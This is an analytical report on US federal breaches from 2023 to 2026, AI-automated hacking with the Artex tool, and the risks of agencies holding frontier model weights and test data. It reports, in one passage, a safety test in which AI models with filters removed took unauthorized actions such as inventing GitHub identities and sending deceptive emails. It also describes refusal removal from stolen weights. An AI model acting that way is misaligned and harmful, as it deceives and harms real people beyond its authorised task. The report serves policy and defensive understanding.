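When the story broke, Murphy and Bleiberg wrote that it was unclear who was responsible. SecurityWeek's *Treasury’s OCC Says Hackers Had Access to 150,000 Emails* added that it was unclear whether the breach was related to the 2024 Treasury intrusion. No official attribution has become public since, and the OCC's 2025 and 2026 cybersecurity reports do not name a culprit.

Espionage is a natural guess because the intruder stayed for a long time, read senior officials' mail, and made no publicly known ransom demand. The OCC intrusion began at about the same time as Storm-0558's theft of government email from Exchange Online, but the overlap is very weak evidence of a connection. Storm-0558 relied on a stolen Microsoft key, which the company disabled in late June 2023, and the OCC's intruder kept reading mail through the service account for another 19 months.

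SIFMA and its co-signers nevertheless cited the OCC and Treasury incidents together as evidence of "persistent and sophisticated nation state attacks". They offered no evidence that a state was behind the OCC breach. The public facts do not suggest much sophistication either, although the unexplained theft of the credentials may have required some.

The case is therefore much better evidence of what a state could do than of what states have done. If the intruder was a criminal, we learn nothing from the breach about whether foreign governments want supervisory information. It would still suggest they could get it, because a capable intelligence service can do most of what a criminal can and has less need to make money quickly.

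### The banks pull back

Many banks that the OCC supervises did not know about the breach until the press reported it in April, according to Sagalow (2025) of S&P Global, who cited the Wall Street Journal. Several of the largest banks then limited what they sent to the OCC.

JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon paused electronic sharing with the agency, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025). Accounts of Bank of America's response differ. Banking Dive, citing the Wall Street Journal, wrote that it had also paused, while Bursztynsky's *Major U.S. banks pause data sharing with this federal bureau* cites a Bloomberg report that it was moving to electronic channels it considered more secure. It may have done one and then the other. Citi changed nothing because it did not usually email such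 material, a source told Banking Dive.

The reports describe a pause in electronic transfers but no refusal to be examined. Advisers told Sagalow that banks could use paper or flash drives, though both are less efficient. Platforms for sharing encrypted files are more practical, and the Securities and Exchange Commission already uses them. They protect a file on its way to the regulator, but its contents become vulnerable to email hackers if an examiner then pastes them into an email.

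Hood told banks that examiners would work with each of them on a secure way to send what the agency required. But SIFMA and its co-signers wrote that some examiners still expected banks to send sensitive data through the usual channels, even while headquarters was handling the breach and many firms had disconnected. The groups wanted regulators to suspend requests for information after a breach. A short suspension seems reasonable, but this intrusion took months to investigate, and a regulator that requested no information for that long might miss a failing bank.

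The OCC also promised to tell each bank if the intruder had accessed information specific to it, and to give all banks a list of the email domains in the stolen messages so that they could check their records for what they had sent. Mandiant began reviewing BankNet and Large File Transfer, two systems that banks use to send documents to the agency, and the OCC asked CrowdStrike to do the same. The agency was also hiring outside lawyers to evaluate its security policies.

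In June, four months after the discovery, firms were still working out how to reconnect. By then the OCC had provided statements from outside experts that particular systems were secure. Some banks apparently wanted more, and the trade groups objected to any attempt to force banks to reconnect fully before they had met their own internal standards.

### A duty to share, and no say over storage

Banks can negotiate with most outside companies that hold their secrets. A contract can require encryption, inspections and a prompt warning after a breach, and a bank can drop a supplier it is unhappy with. Regulators expect banks to do this. In 2023 the OCC and two other agencies issued guidance on managing the risks from third parties.

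None of this works with the regulator itself. The law requires banks to hand over what examiners need, and a bank can't make the OCC sign a security contract. A bank could leave the OCC by switching from a national to a state charter, but its new regulators would want much the same files. AI developers that share information with government testers by agreement have more freedom to set conditions.

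Banks also have legal and contractual duties to protect other parties' information, so Goss thought it wasn't "crazy" for them to hold back. The trade groups argued that a bank forced to reconnect too early might break its own rules on third-party risk. That argument is slightly circular, since banks write those rules, but they write them because the OCC's examiners check for them.

One former OCC enforcement official thought the pause undermined the basis of the agency's power to examine banks, according to GRC Report's *OCC Email Breach Prompts JPMorgan & BNY Mellon to Curb Data Sharing*. This seems too strong for a pause that left other channels open. But the official has a point about where it could lead, because a bank that can decide when a channel is safe enough can also slow down an examination that is going badly. Only the largest banks have much leverage, though. Of the 961 banks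 the OCC supervised in September 2025, 695 had less than $1 billion in assets, and few of those could risk annoying their examiner.

The trade groups' best argument was that regulators are too slow to warn the firms they supervise. A bank must notify its regulator within 36 hours of determining that it has had a serious computer-security incident. The OCC confirmed its intrusion on February 12 and wrote to bank chief executives 61 days later. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the OCC, because a bank's 36 hours also start only when it decides that an incident is serious enough. The OCC decided this on April 7 and announced it the next day. But even then it did not tell individual banks whether their information was in the emails, and a bank can't warn its customers or change its defences based on a general announcement.

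The groups read federal law as requiring agencies to notify affected companies only "as expeditiously as practicable and without unreasonable delay." The groups asked for a 72-hour limit, which a joint working group of regulators and industry had recommended in 2022, after SolarWinds. They complained that regulators had not carried out the working group's recommendations. As evidence, they cited a second agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose inspector general reported in May 2025 that the bureau did not properly restrict access to supervisory information and had no defined process for telling firms about a breach.

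The groups' most ambitious request was that banks keep their most sensitive files on their own systems. Examiners would read them at the bank, or on a bank-owned computer that limits copying and printing. An intruder at the OCC would then find much less and would have to break into banks one at a time to get the rest.

This would also give banks considerable control over their own examination. A bank could see which documents an examiner opened, and examiners would find it harder to compare banks. The groups also wanted to be able to redact open vulnerabilities and details of weak controls, which are among the main things a cybersecurity examiner needs to see. Small banks might not store the files any more safely than the OCC does. The examiners' own conclusions, which a thief might value most, would still be on the agency's systems. On-site reading would be a poor rule for all documents,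 but it makes sense for penetration tests and acquisition plans, which examiners seldom need to keep.

Part of the letter was about an older grievance. The groups asked regulators to combine their examinations, and reported that firms received an average of 100 requests for information before an examination and 75 to 100 more during it, a quarter of which duplicated other agencies' requests. Banks would want fewer requests even if nobody had hacked the OCC, but they are right that collecting fewer documents would leave less for hackers to steal.

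### What had changed by late 2026

On the evening of February 25, 2026, soon after the OCC took new precautions, an independent security researcher told the agency that he had found a flaw affecting BankNet and related systems. The OCC fixed it the next day and suspended access, as Independent Banker's *OCC reports BankNet vulnerability* (2026) reported on March 2.

The OCC listed nine affected systems, including Large File Transfer and others for tracking banks' applications and assessing money laundering risk. After reviewing months of activity logs, it concluded that only the researcher had got in during the period it examined and that no data had left the systems. It then brought them back online.

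The agency handled this much better than the email breach. It had a policy that encouraged outsiders to report flaws, it acted within a day, and banks heard about the flaw within a week. But Mandiant had been reviewing the same two systems, BankNet and Large File Transfer, ten months earlier. Either Mandiant missed the flaw or it appeared after the review, and the OCC did not say which. Banks that had moved from email to the portal for safety had good reason to be annoyed.

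In its June 2026 cybersecurity report, the OCC described several lasting changes. Three outside security companies now help it assess its defences, including those of BankNet. It has sped up its adoption of CISA's recommended settings for Microsoft 365, the product suite that includes its email, and added monitoring and alerts for settings that drift away from them. These Microsoft 365 measures cover the email system, which the all-clear of March 2024 did not, but they may not catch a stolen service account reading mail, because that doesn't require changing a setting. The OCC also reported having technology to detect data leaving its network, but it had listed the same technology in 2025.

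The report also shows how far the agency had moved on the trade groups' four requests.

| What the groups asked for in June 2025 | What the OCC reported in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hold regulators to the security standards they set for banks | In fiscal 2026 it began aligning its own controls with the program its examiners use to assess banks |
| Let banks keep sensitive files on their own systems | No such option |
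| Notify affected firms within 72 hours | No deadline for notifying firms |
| Combine examinations and collect less data | Joint cybersecurity reviews of the largest banks, which it already took part in before the letter |

The first change is the most promising because the OCC's examiners know what good bank security looks like and can apply the same tests to their own agency. The OCC can also make this change without giving up any power, whereas letting banks keep their files or accepting a deadline for admitting a breach would take away some of its control. The OCC's report includes neither of those measures.

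## The breaches of 2025 and 2026, and attacks aided by AI

In the summer of 2025, a few months after the OCC warned banks about its email, two more breaches became public. Hackers used flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint to break into document servers at several federal bodies, and the federal courts found that someone had broken into their electronic filing system. In November 2026, four breaches became public within about a week. Unnamed officials think that hackers linked to China used an AI tool in three of them.

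### SharePoint, July 2025

Agencies use SharePoint to store and share documents, so a SharePoint server can hold the same drafts and attachments as staff mailboxes. The flaws affected only the version that customers run on their own machines. A researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. Microsoft issued patches on July 8, but they were incomplete, and attackers found a way around them. On July 18, Eye Security, a Dutch company, noticed a wave of attacks, and Microsoft released better fixes over the next three days.

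Installing the fix didn't necessarily remove an intruder. The attackers copied cryptographic keys from the servers, which let them forge data that a patched server would still trust. An agency therefore had to replace its keys as well.

The Energy Department confirmed that the attacks had reached its systems, including those of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which the SolarWinds hackers had also entered. It said few machines were affected, partly because it relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud. That explanation was fair for the 2025 attacks, though the cloud itself had been breached in 2023. Press reports also named the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health as victims. No company is publicly known to have lost files through these servers.

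Microsoft said on July 22 that two Chinese state groups, which it calls Linen Typhoon and Violet Typhoon, had exploited the flaws, as had a third group that it believed was based in China. The Chinese government denied involvement. Microsoft had a good view of the technical evidence, but the US government did not make its own attribution at the time.

Microsoft dated the first attempts to July 7, the day before it released its patches. Through one of its programs, the company tells security firms about flaws shortly before it fixes them, and Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether someone in the program had leaked the details. Microsoft later limited what some Chinese members received. Nobody has publicly proved a leak, and attackers can find flaws on their own, but the suspicion shows that sharing secrets in advance requires every recipient to be trustworthy.

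### Sealed files in the federal courts

A company that sues over a stolen trade secret often has to show the secret to a judge. It files the document under seal so the public cannot read it. Most sealed documents have been stored in CM/ECF, the same electronic system that holds the public ones, along with search warrants and papers that identify informants.

Politico reported on August 6, 2025 that hackers had broken into this system and that court officials had realized around July 4 how serious the breach was. On August 7, the judiciary's administrative office acknowledged the attacks and promised more protection for sensitive documents, but did not say who was responsible. The following week, the New York Times reported that investigators had evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. The hackers had searched for mid-level criminal cases in New York and elsewhere, including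 some involving people with Russian or Eastern European surnames.

Those searches suggest that the intruders were looking for information about prosecutions rather than products. Even so, someone who can open a sealed criminal file is close to being able to open a sealed patent case, and it isn't publicly known which commercial files the intruders read. The attribution rests on reports, and other groups may also have been in the system.

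The judiciary had already reported an apparent compromise of CM/ECF in January 2021, after the SolarWinds disclosures, and told courts to take the most sensitive filings off the system. Lawyers were to deliver these "highly sensitive documents" on paper or on a device such as a thumb drive, and clerks were to keep them on a computer not connected to the network. Jerrold Nadler, who then chaired the House Judiciary Committee, said in 2022 that three hostile foreign actors had attacked CM/ECF in 2020.

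The rule probably protected the documents it covered. No theft of the copies on stand-alone computers has been publicly reported, and a hacker abroad has no easy way to reach them. But courts that issued orders under the rule typically limited it to matters such as national security investigations, and to trade secrets or source code whose exposure could have national or international consequences. They said most sealed filings would not qualify, so an ordinary company's formula or customer list stayed on the system that the judiciary had just called compromised.

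The rule also removed some of the pressure to repair CM/ECF, which was the harder job. Politico reported that the 2025 intruders exploited weaknesses the judiciary had known about since the earlier breach. In June 2025, just before the new breach was discovered, Judge Michael Scudder, who led the judiciary's technology committee, told Congress that the system was outdated and needed replacing. Senator Ron Wyden complained to Chief Justice John Roberts that the courts set their own security standards and then neglected basic ones. Neither FISMA nor CISA's directives apply to the courts, so nobody outside the judiciary could order a repair.

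After the 2025 breach, some district courts moved more kinds of sealed filings off the system and onto paper. A court with thousands of sealed paper documents can't search them electronically or quickly send them to a judge in another city. A regulator would face the same trade-off. Keeping files off the network works well for a few documents that staff seldom open, but badly for those they need every day.

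### Four breaches in November 2026

| Body | Date | What hackers reached | Reported untouched | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agriculture Department | Discovered in the week of November 16 | Unclear; staff took internal applications and farmer-payment systems offline | Nothing specified | Reported: hackers linked to China "likely" |
| FBI | November 19 | The National Crime Information Center, a police database | Nothing specified | Reported: hackers linked to China "likely" |
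| CIA and at least two other spy agencies | Public on November 24 | An unclassified system for analysing open sources | Classified material | Reported: hackers linked to China, with more confidence |
| FinCEN | Public on November 24 | "A limited subset" of its systems | Databases of bank reports and company ownership | Absent |

The Agriculture Department's breach had the most visible effects, because the systems staff took offline help pay farmers. But an outage is weak evidence of theft, since defenders often disconnect machines that an intruder never reached.

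Police across the United States use the FBI's crime database to check for outstanding warrants, fugitives and missing people. A foreign intelligence service could use it to find out whether any of its agents were wanted. President Trump appeared to confirm the breach on November 21, when he told Fox News that it was "not good", according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Straits Times. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said on television the next day that the FBI was dealing with the incident "in the ordinary course."

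This was at least the FBI's third incident of the year. The FBI had declared a major incident in March over the system that held surveillance data, and a criminal group had broken into its jobs website in September. *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026) counts this as the second incident, leaving out the one in March.

The spy agencies' system searches public and commercial material, such as social media posts and satellite images, for insights. The other two agencies were the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It was unclear what information the hackers got, but The Straits Times noted that data sold by commercial vendors can be highly revealing, especially in combination. One person familiar with the matter said the problem was resolved, and *Unclassified intel system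 hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes a source as saying that no other systems were "currently at risk."

The FinCEN case matters most to companies because the agency keeps a database of banks' reports on customers they suspect of crimes, and another of who really owns certain companies. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying there was no evidence of a breach of either database. The FBI and CISA were helping to investigate. The electronic filing site kept working, although FinCEN warned that some services might be unavailable and gave banks a hotline for urgent reports. *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that filers got until December 30 to catch up.

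The spokesperson's assurance deserves some caution because it came within about a day of the public notice. The OCC said in February 2025 that it had no indication of any impact on the financial sector "at this time", and six weeks later it declared a major incident. FinCEN's investigators may turn out to be right, but they can't have read the logs of every affected system so early.

### How firm is the link to China?

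On November 24, investigators did not know who had broken into the spy agencies' system. Two people familiar with the matter told the New York Times that early signs, including the use of Artex, an AI hacking tool written by a Chinese engineer, pointed to China. By December 4, officials thought hackers linked to China were most likely behind the intrusion, and some officials and experts thought the same hackers had probably breached the FBI and the Agriculture Department, according to *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026).

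All of this comes from unnamed sources, so it is reported attribution. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) recorded that the FBI and the White House did not respond to Reuters and that CISA declined to comment. Beijing routinely denies such allegations.

The use of Artex in all three attacks seems to be weaker evidence of Chinese involvement than the New York Post suggested. The Post treated it as a major sign, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026). But Artex was free to download for months, and criminals have used it to steal customer data from South Korean financial companies. Three intrusions a few days apart that used the same public tool may be the work of one attacker, or the tool may just be popular.

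Better evidence would come from the servers behind the attacks, as it did in the FBI's affidavit about the 2024 Treasury intrusion. SpyCloud, a Texas security firm, gave the New York Times research from a server that the hackers appeared to have rented. Officials may also have intelligence that they can't publish. Their growing confidence after two weeks of investigation is therefore stronger evidence than the hackers' choice of tool.

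Both the extent of the damage and the identity of the attackers are uncertain. Infobae's *Con la ayuda de la inteligencia artificial, China habría hackeado varias agencias* (2026), a Spanish version of the New York Times article, said it was unclear how far the breaches went, or whether China had done more than the opportunistic probing seen in the past. But officials and experts found it unusual for so many intrusions to succeed at once.

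The FinCEN attack doesn't belong on this list because, as of November 25, no group had claimed it and officials had not linked anyone to it. Greig mentioned it alongside Treasury breaches in 2024 and 2025 that he attributed to Chinese state-backed groups, but the 2025 case was the breach of the OCC's email, which no government has officially blamed on anyone. If others repeat this grouping, people could easily come to blame China for the FinCEN attack too.

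### Criminals, activists and unknown intruders

Several other federal breaches of 2026 had nothing to do with a foreign state, as far as anyone has shown:

- In August, a ransomware attack hit the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives. The bureau declared a major incident and said that the affected system contained information about targets of its investigations.
- In September, a criminal group called ShinyHunters broke into the FBI's jobs website and allegedly stole information about every FBI employee. Police have arrested several people, one of them a Canadian cybersecurity expert.
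- In October, hackers took down a platform that all the federal bankruptcy courts use.
- Also in October, activists calling themselves the Department of Peace claimed responsibility for obtaining Homeland Security personnel records, Nextgov/FCW reported. They said they were protesting against immigration enforcement.

The Defense and Transportation departments also had breaches. Greig reasonably lists most of these incidents with the suspected Chinese ones in a news story about a bad year, but anyone judging what foreign governments want has to separate the two groups. These incidents are still evidence of how well agencies are defended. If a ransomware gang can reach the names of people under investigation, a well-funded intelligence service probably can too, and it wouldn't reveal itself by demanding a ransom.

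### What Artex is

Companies often hire people to attack their networks and report the weaknesses. Artex is software that automates this work, which is called penetration testing. The user describes a goal in ordinary words, and AI agents choose and carry out the steps with little supervision. Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer, released Artex online in the summer of 2026 as a tool for defenders. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, dates the release to August, but other accounts give July.

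Artex has no AI model of its own but can work with almost any large language model, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The FBI found that attackers mostly chose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash models, which were cheap and fairly capable and had few visible safeguards. American developers can make their own models refuse to help with hacking, but this does little to stop Artex's users, who can switch to another model.

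The tool is less exotic than its reputation, since it usually works by trying known flaws that the target has not yet patched. It is effective because most large organizations have some neglected machines, which the FBI says it is good at finding. The bureau's examples were supplier portals, old services and applications that different parts of an organization had built separately. OPM did not have a full list of its own servers in 2014, so it would have been especially vulnerable.

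Li said on October 8 that criminals had abused his software, denied responsibility for their crimes and removed the code. By then, others had made copies and modified versions, and a commercial edition was circulating. The security company Censys counted more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed on the internet by early November. A later count found 8,427 over almost six months, 7,596 of which first appeared after Li removed the code, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, but even allowing for them, the removal clearly didn't stop the spread.

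Microsoft said that Chinese state-backed hackers used Artex in an attack on ConnectWise, a company whose software manages other companies' computers. The FBI said in its alert, as reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026), that the attack led to attempted logins at more than 2,250 of ConnectWise's customers' systems. This was the same general kind of supply-chain compromise as the BeyondTrust one, at a pace that would previously have required a large team.

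### Speed, cost and stealth

The FBI says some Artex intrusions went from picking a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. These were presumably among the fastest, but even an intrusion that took a day would be a problem for defenders. CISA's deadline for fixing the BeyondTrust flaw in February 2026 was three days. The State Department noticed the Exchange hackers in June 2023, about a month after their campaign began. By its own later account, that was two days after they first got into its mail, which is enough time for an automated intruder to have copied a mailbox and left.

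The tool also reduces the skill and staff needed for an attack. The FBI said that people with minimal technical skill could run complex operations against several targets at once. Some attackers use AI without paying for it. Greig reported that Amazon found groups linked to China that stole access keys for AI models and used them to hunt for more. A contractor that once needed dozens of trained staff could do the same work with fewer, or attack many more agencies with the staff it has.

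Artex is only the best-known example. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that Chinese hackers were using. The hackers had reworked exploits and written phishing pages with Anthropic's Claude Code and a DeepSeek model. They stole employee data from a Thai government system and got into an Afghan one that handles citizens' complaints, while their work on American targets was still at an early stage, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). They also attacked financial companies, so it is hard to tell whether they worked for a government, themselves or both.

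Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about skill in a September 2026 report, which described a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, summarized the conclusion as being that AI had removed state hackers' advantage in skill. That may be true of breaking in, but states still have other advantages, such as patience, money, and analysts who know which of 150,000 emails would help a trade negotiator. The advantage in analysts is shrinking too, because language models can read and sort documents quickly.

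Attackers who use Artex lose stealth, because it makes so many attempts that it sets off alarms. Joe Lin, the chief executive of Twenty, an American company that builds offensive cyber tools, said that Artex's users were "trading off on stealth" and on depth. The OPM, OCC and Treasury intruders chose stealth and stayed for months, which gave them time to learn which files mattered and to read new ones as staff wrote them.

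So the quiet intrusions will probably continue. A state could use an automated tool to get into a network, then have a person take over slowly and carefully. It could also use noisy attacks to keep an agency's defenders busy while a second team works elsewhere. Neither tactic has come to light in the November breaches, but both are obvious uses of an inexpensive tool. People still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's summary of a December 5 FBI notice.

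The OCC's logs recorded its intruder's activity, but nobody looked at them for 21 months. A noisy intruder would fill an agency's logs at once, but that helps only if the logs trigger alerts that a person or a program can act on within hours, including at night and on weekends. Agencies can use AI to act on these alerts and to find their own flaws before attackers do. US officials say AI is already uncovering some flaws that need quick patches.

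An agency that patches within a day will sometimes break its own systems, but testing each patch for a month leaves the flaw open to software that needs only hours to exploit it. Officials and security organizations warned in 2026 that hurried fixes would cause more outages. A string of failures that November included a national halt to air traffic and the disruption at the NSA. Stanton (2026) reported in *What is ARTEX?* that officials had not linked any of those outages to the tool or to a cyberattack.

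AI may also weaken the encryption that keeps intruders from reading the files they steal. On December 2, 2026, the NSA said that discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials said the risk was not immediate and widespread. If the threat grows, intruders could become able to read encrypted files they copied years ago.

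### The state of federal defence

CISA, which helps defend civilian agencies, has been working with far fewer people. Axios reported in June 2025 that about 1,000 employees, close to a third of the workforce, had left since the start of the year. The agency has had no Senate-confirmed director for nearly two years. In November 2026, Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the head of security at the data company Palantir, for the job, according to Nextgov/FCW.

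Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, called the December report on China "a call to action" and urged the administration to rebuild CISA. He is a political opponent of the president, and nobody has shown that a larger CISA would have stopped any of the November breaches. CISA had more staff in 2020 and missed SolarWinds, and in 2023 a State Department team, not CISA, caught the Exchange hackers. The stronger argument for more staff is that CISA has to help several victims at once after a breach, and smaller bodies without their own specialists will wait the longest.

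CISA has continued its work, publishing guidance on tools like Artex in early December and saying that it had responded to incidents at federal, state and local bodies. The government has also targeted attackers' equipment. In August 2026, federal authorities disrupted a China-backed operation that had for years used hijacked internet-connected devices against critical industries and federal agencies (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Such disruptions slow attackers down and cost them money, but hijacked devices are plentiful, and a capable group can usually collect more.

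During the breaches, Trump removed his cyber director after criticism of the November outages and temporarily gave the job to Clayton, who was already running the intelligence agencies. The White House was also reorganizing how it makes and carries out cyber policy, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026). Clayton at least has direct access to intelligence on who is attacking. But his own office was one of the agencies in the open-source breach, and he is running the intelligence agencies while coordinating the defence of every civilian department, which is a full-time job in itself.

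The loss of the Cyber Safety Review Board in January 2025 has left outsiders with less detail about breaches. The Board's report described the 2023 Exchange intrusion in detail, but public knowledge of the hacking of the courts and the four breaches of November 2026 comes mostly from short official notices and unnamed officials. Without fuller accounts, agencies can't easily learn from each other's mistakes, and companies can't judge which agencies have fixed theirs. Inspectors general and the GAO still investigate, but each inspector general covers one department, and neither the inspectors general nor the GAO has the Board's mix of officials and industry experts who could question a supplier such as Microsoft as peers.

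Old technology makes all of this harder. In July 2025 the GAO listed the 11 critical federal systems that most needed modernizing, some of them decades old, and found that several had known security flaws. Agencies keep such systems because replacing them is expensive and risky, and because payments to farmers or retirees can't stop for a year while engineers write new software. Archuleta gave the same reason in 2014 for refusing to shut down OPM's unauthorized systems. That reason was sound then and still is, but an automated tool can now find any known flaw an agency tolerates, even if no one has chosen that agency as a target.

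## What governments now hold about frontier AI models

The agencies in the earlier cases lost personnel files, email and bank supervisors' notes. Since 2024, some of the same agencies have gained access to frontier AI models or to confidential information about them. The Treasury, which hackers have breached more than once, now helps run the main US review program. The European Commission, which disclosed three breaches in 2026, enforces the EU's AI Act. California also collects reports.

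Developers give these bodies anything from access to an unreleased model to a short incident report. Losing these items could be anything from a disaster to a nuisance, so it helps to rank them by potential harm before looking at the rules.

### Seven kinds of secret

| Information, most harmful first | What a thief could do with it | Does the agency need its own copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run the model without limits | Rarely |
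| Unpatched software flaws that models have found | Break into organizations that use the software | Some details, until there is a patch |
| Access to a version with reduced safeguards | Use it for hacking until the developer cuts off access | No, a supervised login is enough |
| Descriptions of the developer's security | Plan a theft of the weights | No, officials can read them on site |
| Training methods | Build better models | Seldom |
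| Test results | Find the weak points in a model's safeguards | Of the conclusions, yes |
| Incident reports | Learn about weaknesses that the developer hasn't repaired | Yes |

The ranking is a judgement, and neighbouring rows could reasonably swap places.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own computers, where the developer can't see what they do or shut it down. A thief can also train away the model's refusals, so a stolen copy is dangerous even if its safeguards were intact when it was stolen. The thief's advantage wears off, since Chinese models that anyone can download keep arriving close behind the American frontier, as Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. But even a few months' lead would be enough for many break-ins.

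If hackers stole a list of unpatched software flaws, everyone who runs the software would be at risk, including people who have nothing to do with AI. Each flaw loses most of its value to attackers once users install a patch, so the danger depends on how many are unpatched at one time.

Evaluators need to know what a model can do when nothing restrains it, so developers give them versions that refuse less or lack the usual filters. Someone who stole an evaluator's login could use such a version too, but the developer could notice and revoke the login. An agency that runs such tests also has to contain the model, which can cause harm even if no one steals access to it. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested two models with internet access and with key filters against hacking turned off. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations,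 such as inventing GitHub identities and sending deceptive emails. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

Descriptions of a developer's security, like the penetration test results that banks give their regulator, can show an attacker where to start. Training methods may be more useful than weights to a rival developer in the long run because they also apply to the next model. They rank lower here because using them takes chips, staff and time, whereas stolen weights can be used at once.

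Most test results would do little harm if stolen, but a report that includes the prompts that got past a model's safeguards would show the thief how to do the same until the developer fixes the problem. Many incident reports would only embarrass the company, but the serious ones describe flaws that haven't been fixed.

An agency needs its own copy of information that it must act on quickly, compare across companies or produce later as evidence, such as incident reports and test conclusions. It almost never needs a copy of a model's weights, because an evaluator can send questions to the model while it runs on the developer's machines.

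The main exception is classified testing. Officials can't send classified questions about weapons or hacking to a company's ordinary servers, so either the developer has to provide a secure facility or the government has to run the model itself. The US Energy Department has already done the latter, and its supercomputers were the first to host frontier models in classified settings, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering government work. Hosting a model normally means having its weights on the machine.

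The government is also a customer. In a memorandum of June 5, 2026, the president told national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Model weights could therefore end up on government computers even if no evaluator asks for them.

### CAISI's agreements

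CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for testing frontier models, relies on agreements with developers. It announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from CAISI's parent agency NIST, states that developers "frequently provide" models with reduced or removed safeguards. NIST did not specify whether developers provide a copy of the model or a login, which greatly affects what someone who hacked CAISI could steal.

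The agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. They give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. This makes sense because CAISI can't employ specialists in every kind of weapon. But each agency that receives a draft report stores it on its own systems, so hackers need to breach only the weakest of those systems to get it.

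CAISI's role has become less certain. Executive Order 14409 only requires other agencies to consult NIST, and Horizon cites reports that some evaluation work may move to the NSA. OpenAI and others in the industry argued for keeping that work at CAISI. In August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part in the new testing program (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

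The NSA has advantages in protecting confidentiality because it works mostly on classified networks and knows far more about intrusions than a standards institute does. But it also breaks into foreign computers, so developers may wonder whether it would test a model that is good at hacking and then use it in its own operations. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned that foreign developers who hand a model to an American spy agency could raise national security concerns in their home countries.

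### What Executive Order 14409 requires

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, largely in response. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks and a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to the most capable models.

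The order put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of this work, in consultation with the White House and NIST. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access to it, and help choose the "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, that get it early.

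The Treasury is an unexpected member of this group because it had done little on AI policy before. But it is responsible for the security of the financial sector, and Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks on the day Anthropic announced Mythos. Horizon found little public information about which Treasury office would lead. The office that helps banks with cybersecurity could do so, and the chief information officer, who runs the department's own systems, might build the technical infrastructure.

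The government gets access for up to 30 days before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. Those partners may have the model for weeks before the public does, so the government's access could start much earlier than 30 days before public release, which is how press accounts often describe it. The order does not require agencies to delete anything when the 30 days are over.

The order makes this access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. Insider risk is the danger that someone with permission to see the model steals or misuses it. Limits on use could address the worry about the NSA. The order doesn't define any of these terms. It doesn't define "access" either, so an agency could comply by logging in to the developer's servers or by taking a full copy of the weights.

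The order also gives developers no right they could enforce against the government in court. If an agency lost a company's model, the company would have to rely on other laws or on its agreement with the agency. Ropes & Gray advised developers to examine the terms carefully before joining because the details of the protections had not yet been negotiated.

The Congressional Research Service wrote that companies that join may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and test results. It also warned that concentrating model details and threat data in federal systems could attract attackers.

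### Gold Eagle, a store of unpatched flaws

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, with help from the NSA, CISA and the White House. AI companies and infrastructure operators can join voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that several groups don't scan the same code, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which are most urgent, and helps get patches to users.

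The White House launched an AI clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on July 14, 2026, according to Hsiao's *White House bets on AI clearinghouse to close gap* (2026). It did not specify which agency would run the clearinghouse from day to day or how sensitive data would be protected, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Anthropic was expected to take part. The Congressional Research Service said the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget.

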